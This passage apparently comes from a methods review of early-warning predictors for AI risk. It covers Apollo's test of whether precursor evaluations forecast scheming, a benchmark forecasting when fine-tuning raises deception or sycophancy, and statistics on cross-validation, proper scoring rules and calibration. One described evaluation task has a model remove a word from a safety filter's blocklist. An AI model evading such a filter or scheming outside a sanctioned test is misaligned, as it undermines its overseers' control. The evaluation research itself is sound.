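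One of the two abilities is reasoning about oneself. In one task, a model had to write an email containing a word that a safety filter was scrambling, so it had to notice the filter and take the word off the blocklist. The other is keeping track of what someone else knows. A model ordered supplies for a party where a user would learn their baby's sex, and it had to delete two emails that would have spoiled the surprise. Every evaluation, including those for scheming, had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

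Apollo ran 22 models on both sets, with 100 attempts per evaluation, and recorded how often each model succeeded. It then looked for a pair of thresholds that would have worked as a warning, meaning that no model scored above the scheming threshold while staying below the precursor threshold. A model that passes only the scheming threshold is a miss, and one that passes only the precursor threshold is a false alarm. Apollo tried ten thresholds for each set at each difficulty level, giving 100 pairs per level and 300 in all.

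Some pairs had few misses, but often because few models passed the scheming threshold. One of Apollo's examples has a scheming threshold of 0.85, which leaves little to miss if hardly any model scores that high. Suppose just one of 22 models passes the scheming threshold. A useless precursor ranks that model in its top five with probability 5/22, or 23%, and a threshold chosen afterwards then catches it with at most four false alarms. If three models pass, a useless precursor ranks all three in its top five only 0.6% of the time. Many of the more demanding pairs, in which the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold, did have misses.

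Apollo also used a straight line to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, but it fit poorly. The easy precursors predicted the easy scheming evaluations better than the medium or hard precursors predicted their counterparts. Apollo describes the easy precursors as somewhat useful and the hard ones as "neutral or actively misleading". The hard precursor tasks often depended on a single unexpected insight, such as noticing that something is altering one's own output, and even very capable models scored zero. Models should be able to complete a precursor task before they are capable of the behaviour it warns of, but at the hard level they did not generally score higher on the precursors than on scheming.

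The scheming evaluations were also imperfect targets, because they measured partly whether a model can scheme and partly whether it tends to. Precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with a general measure of model ability, while scheming scores correlated at 0.41, which is not statistically significant for 22 models. A precursor that mostly tracks general ability is unlikely to predict a tendency that general ability explains only weakly.

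Choosing among 300 threshold pairs and several difficulty levels after the fact can only make the precursors look better, so it cannot explain the disappointing result. Apollo notes that a real forecaster would have done worse because they could not have known in advance which versions would be most predictable. It concludes that the reliability was "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions and recommends measuring the dangerous capability directly where possible. It also calls the work a small piece of evidence because it covers only one set of precursors and one set of targets.

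### A pass mark set in advance

Apollo had no pass mark for its back-test. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) set one before looking at the outcomes, counting a candidate as a predictor only if its AUC was at least 0.85.

Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks a network's weights a little at every step. Verma studied grokking in small networks and found that weight decay largely determined whether they went beyond memorising their examples. Some networks learned to handle new examples but later lost that ability. Verma wanted to predict these long-run outcomes from measurements taken after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The measurements included the size of the weights, accuracy on new examples, and the similarity between attention heads, the components that select which parts of the input to use.

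Verma fitted two statistical models to 998 runs, then tested them on 50 others that used new seeds and two values of weight decay not in the first group. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.834 in training and 0.799 on the 50 new runs. Logistic regression, a simpler method, had 0.678. Verma therefore reported the measurements as "correlational only", meaning they carry some information about the outcome but do not qualify as a predictor.

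Without the pass mark, Verma could easily have presented 0.799 as a success. The result also varied from 0.79 to 0.81 across software versions because the default settings had changed, but even the most flattering version scored below 0.85. Verma did not register the pass mark with an outside body, so readers have to take Verma's word that it was set before the result was known.

Fifty runs, however, cannot tell an AUC of 0.80 from one of 0.85. Verma does not report how many of the 50 were positive. If the split was even, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.063 at an AUC of 0.80, and a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.92. With ten positives and forty negatives the standard error would be 0.089. Under the even split, the pass mark would work like this:

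| True AUC | Chance of scoring at least 0.85 on 25 + 25 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 21% |
| 0.85 | 50% |
| 0.89 | 80% |

A predictor with a true AUC of exactly 0.85 would fail half the time, and it would score 0.799 or lower about 18% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because the 50 runs used only five new seeds and runs that share a seed may resemble each other. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.80 from 0.85 at the usual 5% level, Verma would have needed about 260 runs of each outcome, ten times as many. A pass mark prevents a researcher from changing the standard after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the measurement more precise, so the verdict "correlational only" applies the rule correctly but is weak evidence that the true AUC is below 0.85.

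### Cross-validation on a few cases

Verma had enough runs to keep some separate for testing. With only sixteen cases, a researcher who wants to combine several measurements into one score may have to fit the combination and test it on the same cases. Reusing cases this way matters only when the predictor is fitted to the outcomes. It isn't a problem for EleutherAI's slopes, which were computed from each case's own checkpoints without using labels.

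A model scores too high when tested on the data used to fit it, because the fit adapts to chance patterns in that data. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) measured this effect on hospital records in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*. They split a large set of births into 150 small sets, each with about 25 emergency caesareans and 102 other deliveries, and fitted a model with five predictors to each. The average AUC was 0.741 on the small set used for fitting and 0.681 on all the births outside that set.

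Cross-validation reduces this problem by fitting the predictor on some cases and testing it on the rest, then repeating with different cases left out. The leave-one-out version suits scarce data because each fit uses all the cases but one. With sixteen cases, we score each one using a predictor fitted to the other fifteen. We then pool the sixteen scores and compute one AUC, but this AUC tends to be too low.

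The reason is easiest to see with a predictor that uses no measurements and outputs only the share of positives in its fitting data. When we leave out a positive, five of the other fifteen cases are positive, so the left-out case gets a score of 33%. When we leave out a negative, six are positive, so it gets 40%. Every negative therefore scores above every positive, and the AUC is 0, although a predictor with no information should get 0.5.

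When the signal is weak, real predictors also fall back towards the average of their fitting data. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, give an example with 20 cases, five positive, and a measurement unrelated to the outcome. Ordinary logistic regression got a leave-one-out AUC of 0.17. Ridge regression, which pulls predictions towards the average to avoid overfitting, got 0. In their simulations with realistic data, the bias for ridge regression reached −0.274.

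The size of the bias depends on the method. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports that on random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 and random forests averaged 0.48. A researcher who compares methods by their leave-one-out AUC may therefore choose the one least affected by the bias, even if another would predict better. Both groups found that leave-one-out cross-validation favours less regularized models, which are the most likely to overfit a small dataset.

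Larger test groups do not necessarily help. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, saw AUCs below 0.3 on random data when they split the cases into ten groups and pooled the scores. They recommend shuffling the labels many times and repeating the entire analysis each time. If the average AUC is not close to 0.5, the procedure is biased.

Leave-pair-out cross-validation fixes the problem by comparing only scores from the same fit. Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues proposed it in *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* (2011) for estimating the AUC. We leave out one positive and one negative, fit the predictor to the other fourteen cases, and check whether the left-out positive scores higher than the left-out negative. We repeat this for all 60 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the positive scores higher,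 with ties counting half. The fitting data always contain five positives and nine negatives, so the predictor that reports only the share of positives gives both left-out cases 36%. Every pair is then a tie, and the AUC is correctly 0.5.

Airola and colleagues found that leave-pair-out cross-validation was almost unbiased and that its estimates varied as little as those of the best alternatives. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues confirmed this with simulated sets of 30 cases in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018). When the data contained a real signal, the estimates were slightly low because each fit used fewer cases than the final predictor would. The method needs 60 fits instead of 16, which takes negligible extra computing time for simple statistical models.

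Leave-pair-out ranks the two cases within each pair but doesn't rank all the cases together, so it can't produce an ROC curve. Montoya Perez and colleagues solve this with a tournament. They also compare pairs from the same class, then rank all the cases by how many comparisons each one wins.

Leave-pair-out also has the advantage of using no random splits. When Smith and colleagues repeated ordinary ten-group cross-validation 50 times on one small set of births, changing only the random split, the AUC ranged from 0.594 to 0.773. A researcher who kept trying new splits until the result looked good could raise the AUC more than by finding a better predictor. Averaging 20 splits narrowed the range to 0.669–0.707.

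If several cases come from the same run or model, we have to leave them all out together, because the predictor may otherwise rely on features specific to that run or model. Cross-validation accounts only for the steps that the researcher repeats inside it. If someone looks at all sixteen outcomes, picks the most promising of eight measurements, and then applies leave-pair-out only to that measurement, the selection bias remains. *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026), a small medical study that combined two protein markers, acknowledges that its leave-pair-out result is not independent validation, because the patients had already influenced the choice of features and their weights. To include the selection in cross-validation, we would have to choose among the eight measurements again for each of the 60 pairs, using only the other fourteen cases.

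### Fixing the choices before fresh runs

Pre-registration means writing down the analysis, preferably somewhere public and dated, before the outcomes exist. For an early warning, the researcher would have to specify how to compute the score, which direction signals danger, the last checkpoint to use, the definition of emergence, which runs count, the metric, and the pass mark. The researcher then does new training runs and scores the predictor once.

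Scoring a single predictor on fresh cases removes the extra chance of a lucky score described above. With six fresh positives and ten fresh negatives, a useless predictor has a 2% chance of reaching 0.82, rather than 16% or 50%. The score also has no selection bias, so it is as likely to be too low as any other unbiased measurement from a sample of that size. Howe's blind tests of alarms follow the same principle.

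Writing the plan takes almost no effort, but the fresh runs can use a lot of processor time. Deng and colleagues needed 28 hours per run, even with small models, so sixteen runs would take about 450 hours. The researcher also cannot guarantee that six of the runs will be positive. If an exploit emerges in 10% of runs, there is a 79% chance that sixteen fresh runs will contain fewer than three positives.

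Setting aside half of the existing cases takes less work than collecting new ones, but it leaves too few to test on. With three positives and five negatives, only a perfect AUC is unlikely enough to occur by chance that it passes the usual 5% test. Smith and colleagues found that splitting the data once gave larger errors than every other method they compared.

A strict plan can also force researchers to keep a mistake. Howe's first definition of emergence failed because of one odd late measurement, and a researcher bound by that definition would have had to report a result they knew was wrong. Researchers usually handle this by reporting the planned analysis first and then the corrected one, labelled as a later change. Anyone who then uses the fresh runs to improve the predictor needs new runs to test the improvement.

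When no new runs are available, a permutation test can still account for the selection. We shuffle the sixteen outcomes, recompute all eight AUCs at every cutoff and in both directions, and keep the highest. Repeating this thousands of times shows how high the best AUC gets when no predictor works, and it allows for predictors that resemble each other. The test must include everything the researcher tried, even ideas abandoned early. It shows only whether the best result beats chance, not how well the chosen predictor would do on the next run.

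## What do proper scoring rules measure that the AUC does not?

A proper scoring rule scores the probabilities a forecaster states, and the expected score is best when those probabilities match the forecaster's beliefs. The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a forecaster can get a perfect AUC even when the probabilities are badly misleading. Proper scoring rules penalize misleading probabilities, but they require real probabilities, which many early-warning predictors do not produce, and they also have difficulties when there are few cases.

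### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the stated chance of emergence, and let y be 1 if emergence occurred and 0 if it did not. The Brier score of one forecast is (p − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln p if emergence occurred and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. We average either score over all cases, and a lower average is better. If emergence follows a forecast of 80%, the Brier score is 0.04 and the logarithmic score is 0.22. If it does not, the scores are 0.64 and 1.61.

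Scoring conventions differ between papers, so readers need to know which one a paper uses. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Recent papers mostly treat them as losses, so lower is better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The original formula in Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) counts the error twice, once for the event and once for its absence, so it runs from 0 to 2.

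Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system" by stating something they did not believe. The proof that his score achieves this is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. Any other p makes the expected score worse, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has zero slope in p only at p = q.

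Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test, such as the absolute difference between p and y. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which is lowest at p = 0 for any q below one half. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% therefore does best by stating zero, and a developer who inspects every run with a stated chance above 5% would skip that run.

The AUC can also reward a dishonest ranking, as Byrne (2015) shows in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*. Byrne's example, restated for exploits, has four types. Types 1 and 2 emerge together with probability 1/2, type 3 emerges alone with probability 7/16, and type 4 emerges alone with probability 1/16. The honest ranking puts types 1 and 2 at the top, and its expected AUC is 31/48, or 0.65. Moving type 3 to the top raises this to 33/48, or 0.69. When type 3 is the only positive, it is in every positive-negative pair,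 so its position matters more. Byrne calls the example contrived and proves that the problem disappears if the outcomes are independent or if the forecaster knows how many positives there will be. Exploits that compete within a run, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, meet neither condition.

Proper scores also relate directly to decisions, a connection that Gneiting and Raftery trace to a 1989 theorem by Schervish. Suppose a developer inspects every run whose stated chance is above a threshold t. That threshold is right if a missed exploit causes a loss of 1 − t and a needless inspection causes a loss of t. A positive with forecast p is missed whenever t is above p, so its average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 − p)²/2. For a negative, the average loss is p²/2. These are half the Brier score, which therefore weights every threshold equally, while the log score weights each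 threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)). The log score gives a 5% threshold about five times as much weight as a 50% one, which suits developers who worry about unlikely but damaging exploits.

### Three forecasters with the same AUC

Suppose three forecasters each rank six positives above ten negatives. Forecaster C states the very low probabilities from the earlier example.

| Forecaster | Chance given to positives | Chance given to negatives | AUC | Brier score | Log score |
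|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.230 | 0.654 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.360 | 1.473 |
| Constant base rate | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.234 | 0.662 |

Every forecast by A is off by 0.1, so A's Brier score is 0.1², or 0.01, and its log score is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. Every forecast by B is off by 0.48, so B's Brier score is 0.230 and its log score is 0.654. The last row uses the base rate, 6/16, as the forecast for every case, so its Brier score is (6 × 0.625² + 10 × 0.375²)/16, or 0.234.

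B barely beats this constant forecast, and C does much worse. Someone who used C's probabilities without adjusting them would have done better with no ranking and only a rough estimate of how common exploits are.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that show where a forecaster gains or loses. We group the cases by stated probability. Group k has nₖ cases, a stated probability pₖ and an observed frequency of emergence fₖ. With N cases in all and an overall base rate f,

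Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

reliability = Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²/N,

resolution = Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)²/N,

uncertainty = f(1 − f).

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much the frequency of emergence differs between the groups. Uncertainty is the Brier score from always forecasting the base rate, and the forecaster cannot change it.

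Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the decomposition intuitively, by replacing every forecast with the observed frequency in its group. Reliability is how much this replacement improves the Brier score, and resolution is how much better the replacement forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate. The same method works for the log score.

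Forecasters A, B and C all have a resolution of 0.234, equal to the uncertainty, because each forecaster's two groups separate the outcomes completely. These two terms cancel, so the Brier score equals the reliability term, which is 0.010 for A, 0.230 for B and 0.360 for C. All three have the same information about the runs but express it differently. Zhu and Ebert, in teaching material on weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can fix reliability but not resolution. B's forecasts would be as useful as A's to someone who knew from experience that when B says 52%, an exploit is almost certain.

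Brier tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, and when they gave less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. Their ranking was informative, but most of their probabilities were too high.

Miscalibration in a single group can outweigh the benefit of a good ranking in the Brier score. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs six equally common groups of events with true chances of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. The forecaster states the true chance for every group except the last, for which they say 100%. Reliability, the penalty for miscalibration, is 0.034 and exceeds the resolution of 0.029, so the forecaster's Brier score is slightly worse than that of always forecasting the base rate of 30%. Their AUC is about 0.73, the highest expected value possible for these events, because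 they rank the groups correctly.

### Skill against the base rate

A Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how predictable the cases are. A constant forecast scores 0.25 when half the cases are positive but 0.0099 when 1% are. The skill score compares a forecaster with a reference:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(reference's Brier score).

A skill of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, 0 means they are as good as the reference, and a negative value means they are worse. With the constant base rate as the reference, A has a skill of 0.96, B has 0.02 and C has −0.54.

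Siegert argues that the reference forecast should be the one people would fall back on if they had no other, and that the overall average is often too easy to beat. For early warnings, a better reference might be the rate at which similar recipes or exploit types have emerged before.

Skill scores also have a flaw when there are very few cases. Gneiting and Raftery note that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose there is a single case, the reference forecast is 10%, and a forecaster believes the chance is 30%. The skill score divides the forecaster's Brier score by the reference's, which is 0.81 if emergence occurs and 0.01 if it does not. The same error therefore lowers the skill score 81 times as much when emergence does not occur, and the forecaster gets the best expected skill by stating about 0.5%. This incentive becomes negligible as the number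 of independent forecasts grows, but in a small study it is safer to choose between forecasters by their average Brier scores and use skill only to describe the result.

### AlignmentForecastBench

The benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how these scores behave on more cases than most early-warning studies have. Before a given model is fine-tuned on a given dataset, the forecaster must state the probability that the training will make a particular kind of misbehaviour more common, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). The benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 of these questions, each combining one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour.

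To label the cases, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour, with one misbehaving answer out of four. Each model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. A case counts as positive if the misbehaving answer became more frequent and the rise met two conditions:

- It was statistically significant across the 200 questions, using a paired test at the 5% level.
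- It was larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning produces in the same model.

The researchers needed the second condition because, with this many questions, even a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. To set the limit, they fine-tuned each model on six sets of ordinary factual questions and answers. They took the average change plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and chose the multiple so that harmless training would cross the limit at most 5% of the time.

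The fitting data came from the 12 weaker models, and the test data came from the five most capable models on new datasets. Of the 426 test cases, 95 (22.3%) were positive. Predicting 22.3% for every case would give a Brier score of 0.223 × 0.777, or 0.173.

Their best forecaster is a logistic regression that turns four numbers into a probability. It was fitted to 2,336 cases by minimising the log score. The first two numbers are how often the misbehaviour emerged in the fitting runs and how often the model already misbehaves before fine-tuning. Language models that read the dataset provide the other two by rating how coherently it pushes towards this misbehaviour and how strongly it pushes towards any misbehaviour.

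The skill column below is calculated from the published Brier scores, with the constant base rate as the reference:

| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on four numbers | 0.801 | 0.134 | 0.23 |
| Past rate of each misbehaviour only | 0.713 | 0.153 | 0.12 |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 0.05 |
| Constant base rate | 0.50 | 0.173 | 0 |
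| Inkling, fine-tuned on its own reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 | −0.02 |
| Inkling, without fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.190 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 | −0.19 |
| Constant 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.44 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had almost as high an AUC as the logistic regression, which used the same four numbers, but its probabilities were worse than a constant prediction. The logistic regression's probabilities were fitted to thousands of outcomes, while GPT-5.6 Sol estimated its probabilities without that data. Chen and colleagues add that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the prompt described the rule for emergence but left out the numerical limit for each model.

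Fine-tuning Inkling on its own reasoning improved its Brier score from 0.190 to 0.177, while its AUC fell slightly. Only 12% of the fine-tuning examples were positive, so Inkling may simply have learned to state lower probabilities, which helps its Brier score when 78% of the cases are negative.

Seventeen leading language models did poorly when they received only a description of the case, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. When models forecast the results of their own fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.448. Giving three leading models a table of results from weaker models trained on the same data raised their AUCs from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76.

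The best forecaster's skill of 0.23 is measured against an easy reference. Against the past rate of each misbehaviour, its skill falls to 1 − 0.134/0.153, or 0.12. The remaining gain is real and comes from reading the data. The past rate is the same for every dataset, so its AUC within any one misbehaviour is exactly 0.50, compared with 0.79 for the full forecaster.

Raw Brier scores can mislead because they depend on the share of positives. When Chen and colleagues also required a rise of at least two percentage points, the number of positives fell from 95 to 81 and the Brier score improved from 0.134 to 0.118. They describe this as an improvement, but the constant forecast also improved, from 0.173 to 0.154, so the skill rose only from 0.227 to 0.234. Without the four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol had a Brier score of 0.083 on a subset of 136 cases from two datasets. A constant forecast would do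 equally well on any set with 9% positives, so the difference from 0.134 on all 426 cases may not reflect better forecasting. We can compare Brier scores directly only when they come from the same cases and labels.

The 426 cases are also far from independent. They come from five models and nine datasets, in only 27 model-dataset combinations, with up to 16 kinds of misbehaviour measured in each. The published standard error for the AUC, about 0.027, is probably too small because it comes from resampling individual cases. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

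With five test models, we also learn little about how well the forecaster handles differences between models. Only one of its four numbers depends on the model, and leaving that number out lowers the AUC by only 0.015. Chen and colleagues therefore say their method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is.

### One confident error

The log score has no upper limit, so a single case can decide the result of a small study. Suppose forecaster A gives five of the six positives a 90% chance and all ten negatives a 10% chance, as before, but badly underestimates the remaining positive:

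| Chance given to the missed positive | AUC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.060 | 0.243 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.071 | 0.387 |
| 0.01% | 0.83 | 0.072 | 0.674 |
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.072 | infinite |
| *Constant base rate, for comparison* | 0.50 | 0.234 | 0.662 |

One mistaken forecast of 0.01% makes the log score worse than that of always forecasting the base rate, even though the other fifteen forecasts are excellent. The same error accounts for most of the Brier score, but a single case can add at most 1/16, or 0.0625, to it.

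There is a good argument for the log score's harsher penalty. A developer who was told that an exploit had a 1 in 10,000 chance would probably not have looked for it, and nobody can justify such a small probability from sixteen cases. However, the penalty also makes comparisons unstable. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, a study of forecasting agents, reports that a new method improved the log score from 0.725 to 0.581 on 24 cases. Changing the forecast for one event that occurred from 3% to 95% would alone produce that whole improvement. The Brier score improved from 0.282 to 0.214, and the same change would produce a little over half of that.

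A simple precaution is to limit forecasts in advance to a range such as 1% to 99%. AlignmentForecastBench sets a looser limit by telling language models that 0% and 100% are not allowed.

The Brier score is also uncertain when there are few cases. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual squared errors divided by the square root of the number of cases. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster always says 90% or 10%, each squared error is 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.81 with probability 0.1. The expected Brier score is then 0.09, with a standard error on sixteen cases of 0.24/4, or 0.06. This forecaster would get all sixteen cases right, and so score 0.01 like forecaster A, 19% of the time.

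### Checking calibration with few cases

The usual calibration check sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. On AlignmentForecastBench, this error was 0.05 for the best forecaster and 0.11 to 0.12 for leading models that received only a description of the case.

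Sixteen cases spread over ten bins average fewer than two per bin. If a case is alone in its bin, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 30% differs from it by 42 percentage points on average. Wider bins do not help much. If ten runs each have a forecast of 10%, the chance that none produces an exploit is 35% if the forecast is right and 11% if the true probability is 20%.

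The bins are another source of error because the result can depend on where researchers put the boundaries, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) describes an alternative, isotonic regression, which lets the data determine the groups. It sorts the cases by forecast and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the forecast rises. But if every positive ranks above every negative, no averaging is needed, and the fitted frequencies are 0 for the negatives and 1 for the positives, whatever probabilities the forecaster stated.

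Murphy's decomposition has a similar problem when all sixteen forecasts are different numbers. Each group then contains only one case, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that this makes reliability equal to the whole Brier score and resolution equal to uncertainty. Even a forecaster who picks numbers at random therefore appears to separate the outcomes perfectly.

With larger groups the estimates remain biased. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the standard formulas overestimate the reliability term and underestimate the uncertainty term, while the error in the resolution term can be positive or negative. A perfectly calibrated forecaster still has a positive reliability term, because observed frequencies vary by chance. In a group of n cases with probability p, the squared gap between forecast and frequency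 averages p(1 − p)/n. For two groups with forecasts of 90% and 10%, the expected reliability on sixteen cases is (0.09 + 0.09)/16, or 0.011. Forecaster A's reliability of 0.010 is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. Even with 250 forecasts in six groups, Siegert found that the estimated reliability averaged 0.037, when the true value was 0.034.

Ferro and Fricker subtract an estimate of this chance variation, but they also prove that no decomposition can be entirely unbiased. For forecaster A, their correction raises uncertainty and resolution from 0.234 to 0.250. It leaves reliability unchanged because the observed frequencies in A's two groups are exactly 1 and 0, which makes their estimated chance variation zero.

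One check that works even with few cases is to add up a forecaster's probabilities, which gives the expected number of positives, and compare the total with the actual number. Forecaster A expected 6.4 positives and there were six. Forecaster C expected 0.22, and if C's probabilities were right, the chance of seeing six would be less than one in a million. If the cases are independent, this check detects probabilities that are far too low or too high overall, but it misses errors that cancel out.

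### When the AUC is the only score available

EleutherAI's slopes and Lyu and colleagues' exposure have no Brier or log score because they are not probabilities. The usual way to convert such scores to probabilities is to fit a logistic regression to past scores and outcomes. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten positives per fitted variable. Chen and colleagues had 143 positives, EleutherAI had six in all, and Lyu and colleagues had nine in their core runs.

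A perfect ranking makes it harder to convert scores into probabilities, because logistic regression can always improve its fit by making the curve steeper, until it gives every positive a probability of 1 and every negative a probability of 0. Researchers can penalise steep curves to get less extreme probabilities, but with so few cases the results depend largely on the size of the penalty.

Even a good conversion from scores to probabilities may not carry over to new runs, because exploits could be much rarer in ordinary training than in EleutherAI's study. If positives and negatives still score as before, then by Bayes' rule a score that means a 50% chance at a base rate of 6/16 means only a 1.7% chance at a base rate of 1/100.

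The AUC is a sensible choice in these situations. Byrne describes a trade-off in which the AUC accepts outputs other than probabilities but cannot assess calibration. Without assessing calibration, a developer cannot tell whether the predictor would lead to better decisions than the base rate alone.

The AUC also requires at least one positive and one negative run. A developer who trains a single frontier model, or a researcher whose runs all stay free of exploits, cannot compute one. Probability forecasts can still be scored in these cases. For example, if a forecaster gives each of ten runs a 5% chance of an exploit and none appears, the Brier score is 0.0025.

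Researchers can work around the missing data by recording their own probability estimate beside each raw score before the outcome is known. The Brier score would then reflect both the measurement and the researcher's judgement, so a poor result would not show which was at fault. But this practice would start the record of scores and outcomes needed to convert raw scores into probabilities later.

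## How do precision, partial AUC and cost-based metrics compare with the AUC?

The AUC doesn't account for how common emergence is, how many false alarms a developer can tolerate, or what each kind of error costs. Each metric below accounts for at least one of these. Most need a base rate, a threshold or an estimate of costs, and with six positives and ten negatives, some can take only a few distinct values.

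### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of alarms that are right:

precision = hits/(hits + false alarms).

Suppose a predictor raises alarms on five of six positives and one of ten negatives. Its precision on these cases is 5/6, or 0.83. If emergence occurs in only 2% of ordinary runs, 1,000 runs contain 20 positives and 980 negatives. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, the predictor would produce 16.7 hits and 98 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 16.7/114.7, or 0.15.

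The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds that an alarm is right = odds of emergence × (hit rate/false-alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is 8.3 times the false-alarm rate, so a warning turns odds of 6 to 10 into 5 to 1, and odds of 2 to 98 into about 1 to 6. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, in which precision falls from 0.889 when half the cases are positive to 0.008 when one in a thousand is.

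Ten negatives are too few to make this conversion reliable. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 44.5% (an exact 95% interval). At a base rate of 2%, the precision could therefore be between 0.04 and 0.87, even if we knew the hit rate exactly. For a precision of at least 0.5, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1.7%. To be 95% confident of that, a researcher would need 175 negatives with no false alarms.

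### Average precision

Precision depends on the alarm threshold. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate, also called recall, at every threshold. The area under it (AUPRC) is usually estimated by average precision,

AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ,

where Rₖ and Pₖ are the hit rate and precision at the k-th highest threshold. Without ties, this is the average of the precisions at each positive.

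Consider three rankings of six positives and ten negatives. Each has six misordered pairs and so an AUC of 0.90:

- **Stray negative:** one negative scores above all six positives.
- **Stray positive:** one positive scores below six negatives.
- **Overlap:** the three lowest positives score below one, two and three negatives.

In the stray-negative ranking, the precisions at the six positives are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, which average 0.73. To get a base rate of 2%, we count each negative as 29.4, which gives 294 negatives for the six positives.

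| Ranking | AUC | Average precision, test set | Average precision, 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray negative | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Stray positive | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Overlap | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The differences at 2% are large, but they depend on one or two negatives near the top of the ranking.

The average precision of a random predictor also varies. In a large sample it equals the base rate, so *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends reporting the two together. In a small sample it is higher on average. Baygin and colleagues give the extreme case of one positive and one negative, where the two possible rankings score 1 and 0.5 and average 0.75. For six positives and ten negatives, the average is 0.47, compared with a base rate of 0.375.

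### Should rare events change the choice?

Researchers often recommend precision-recall curves over ROC curves when positives are rare. A main source of this advice is *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), which compares a set of ten positives and ten negatives with a set of five positives and fifteen negatives. A classifier with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40% has the same point on the ROC curve for both sets, but its precision is 0.6 on the first and 0.33 on the second. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people who look only at the ROC curve can easily overestimate how well the classifier would do when positives are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still gives this advice, on the grounds that abundant negatives may dominate the AUC.

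McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject rarity as a reason to prefer the AUPRC. They put the two areas in a similar form by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn and averaging over the positives:

AUC = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false-alarm rate/alarm rate).

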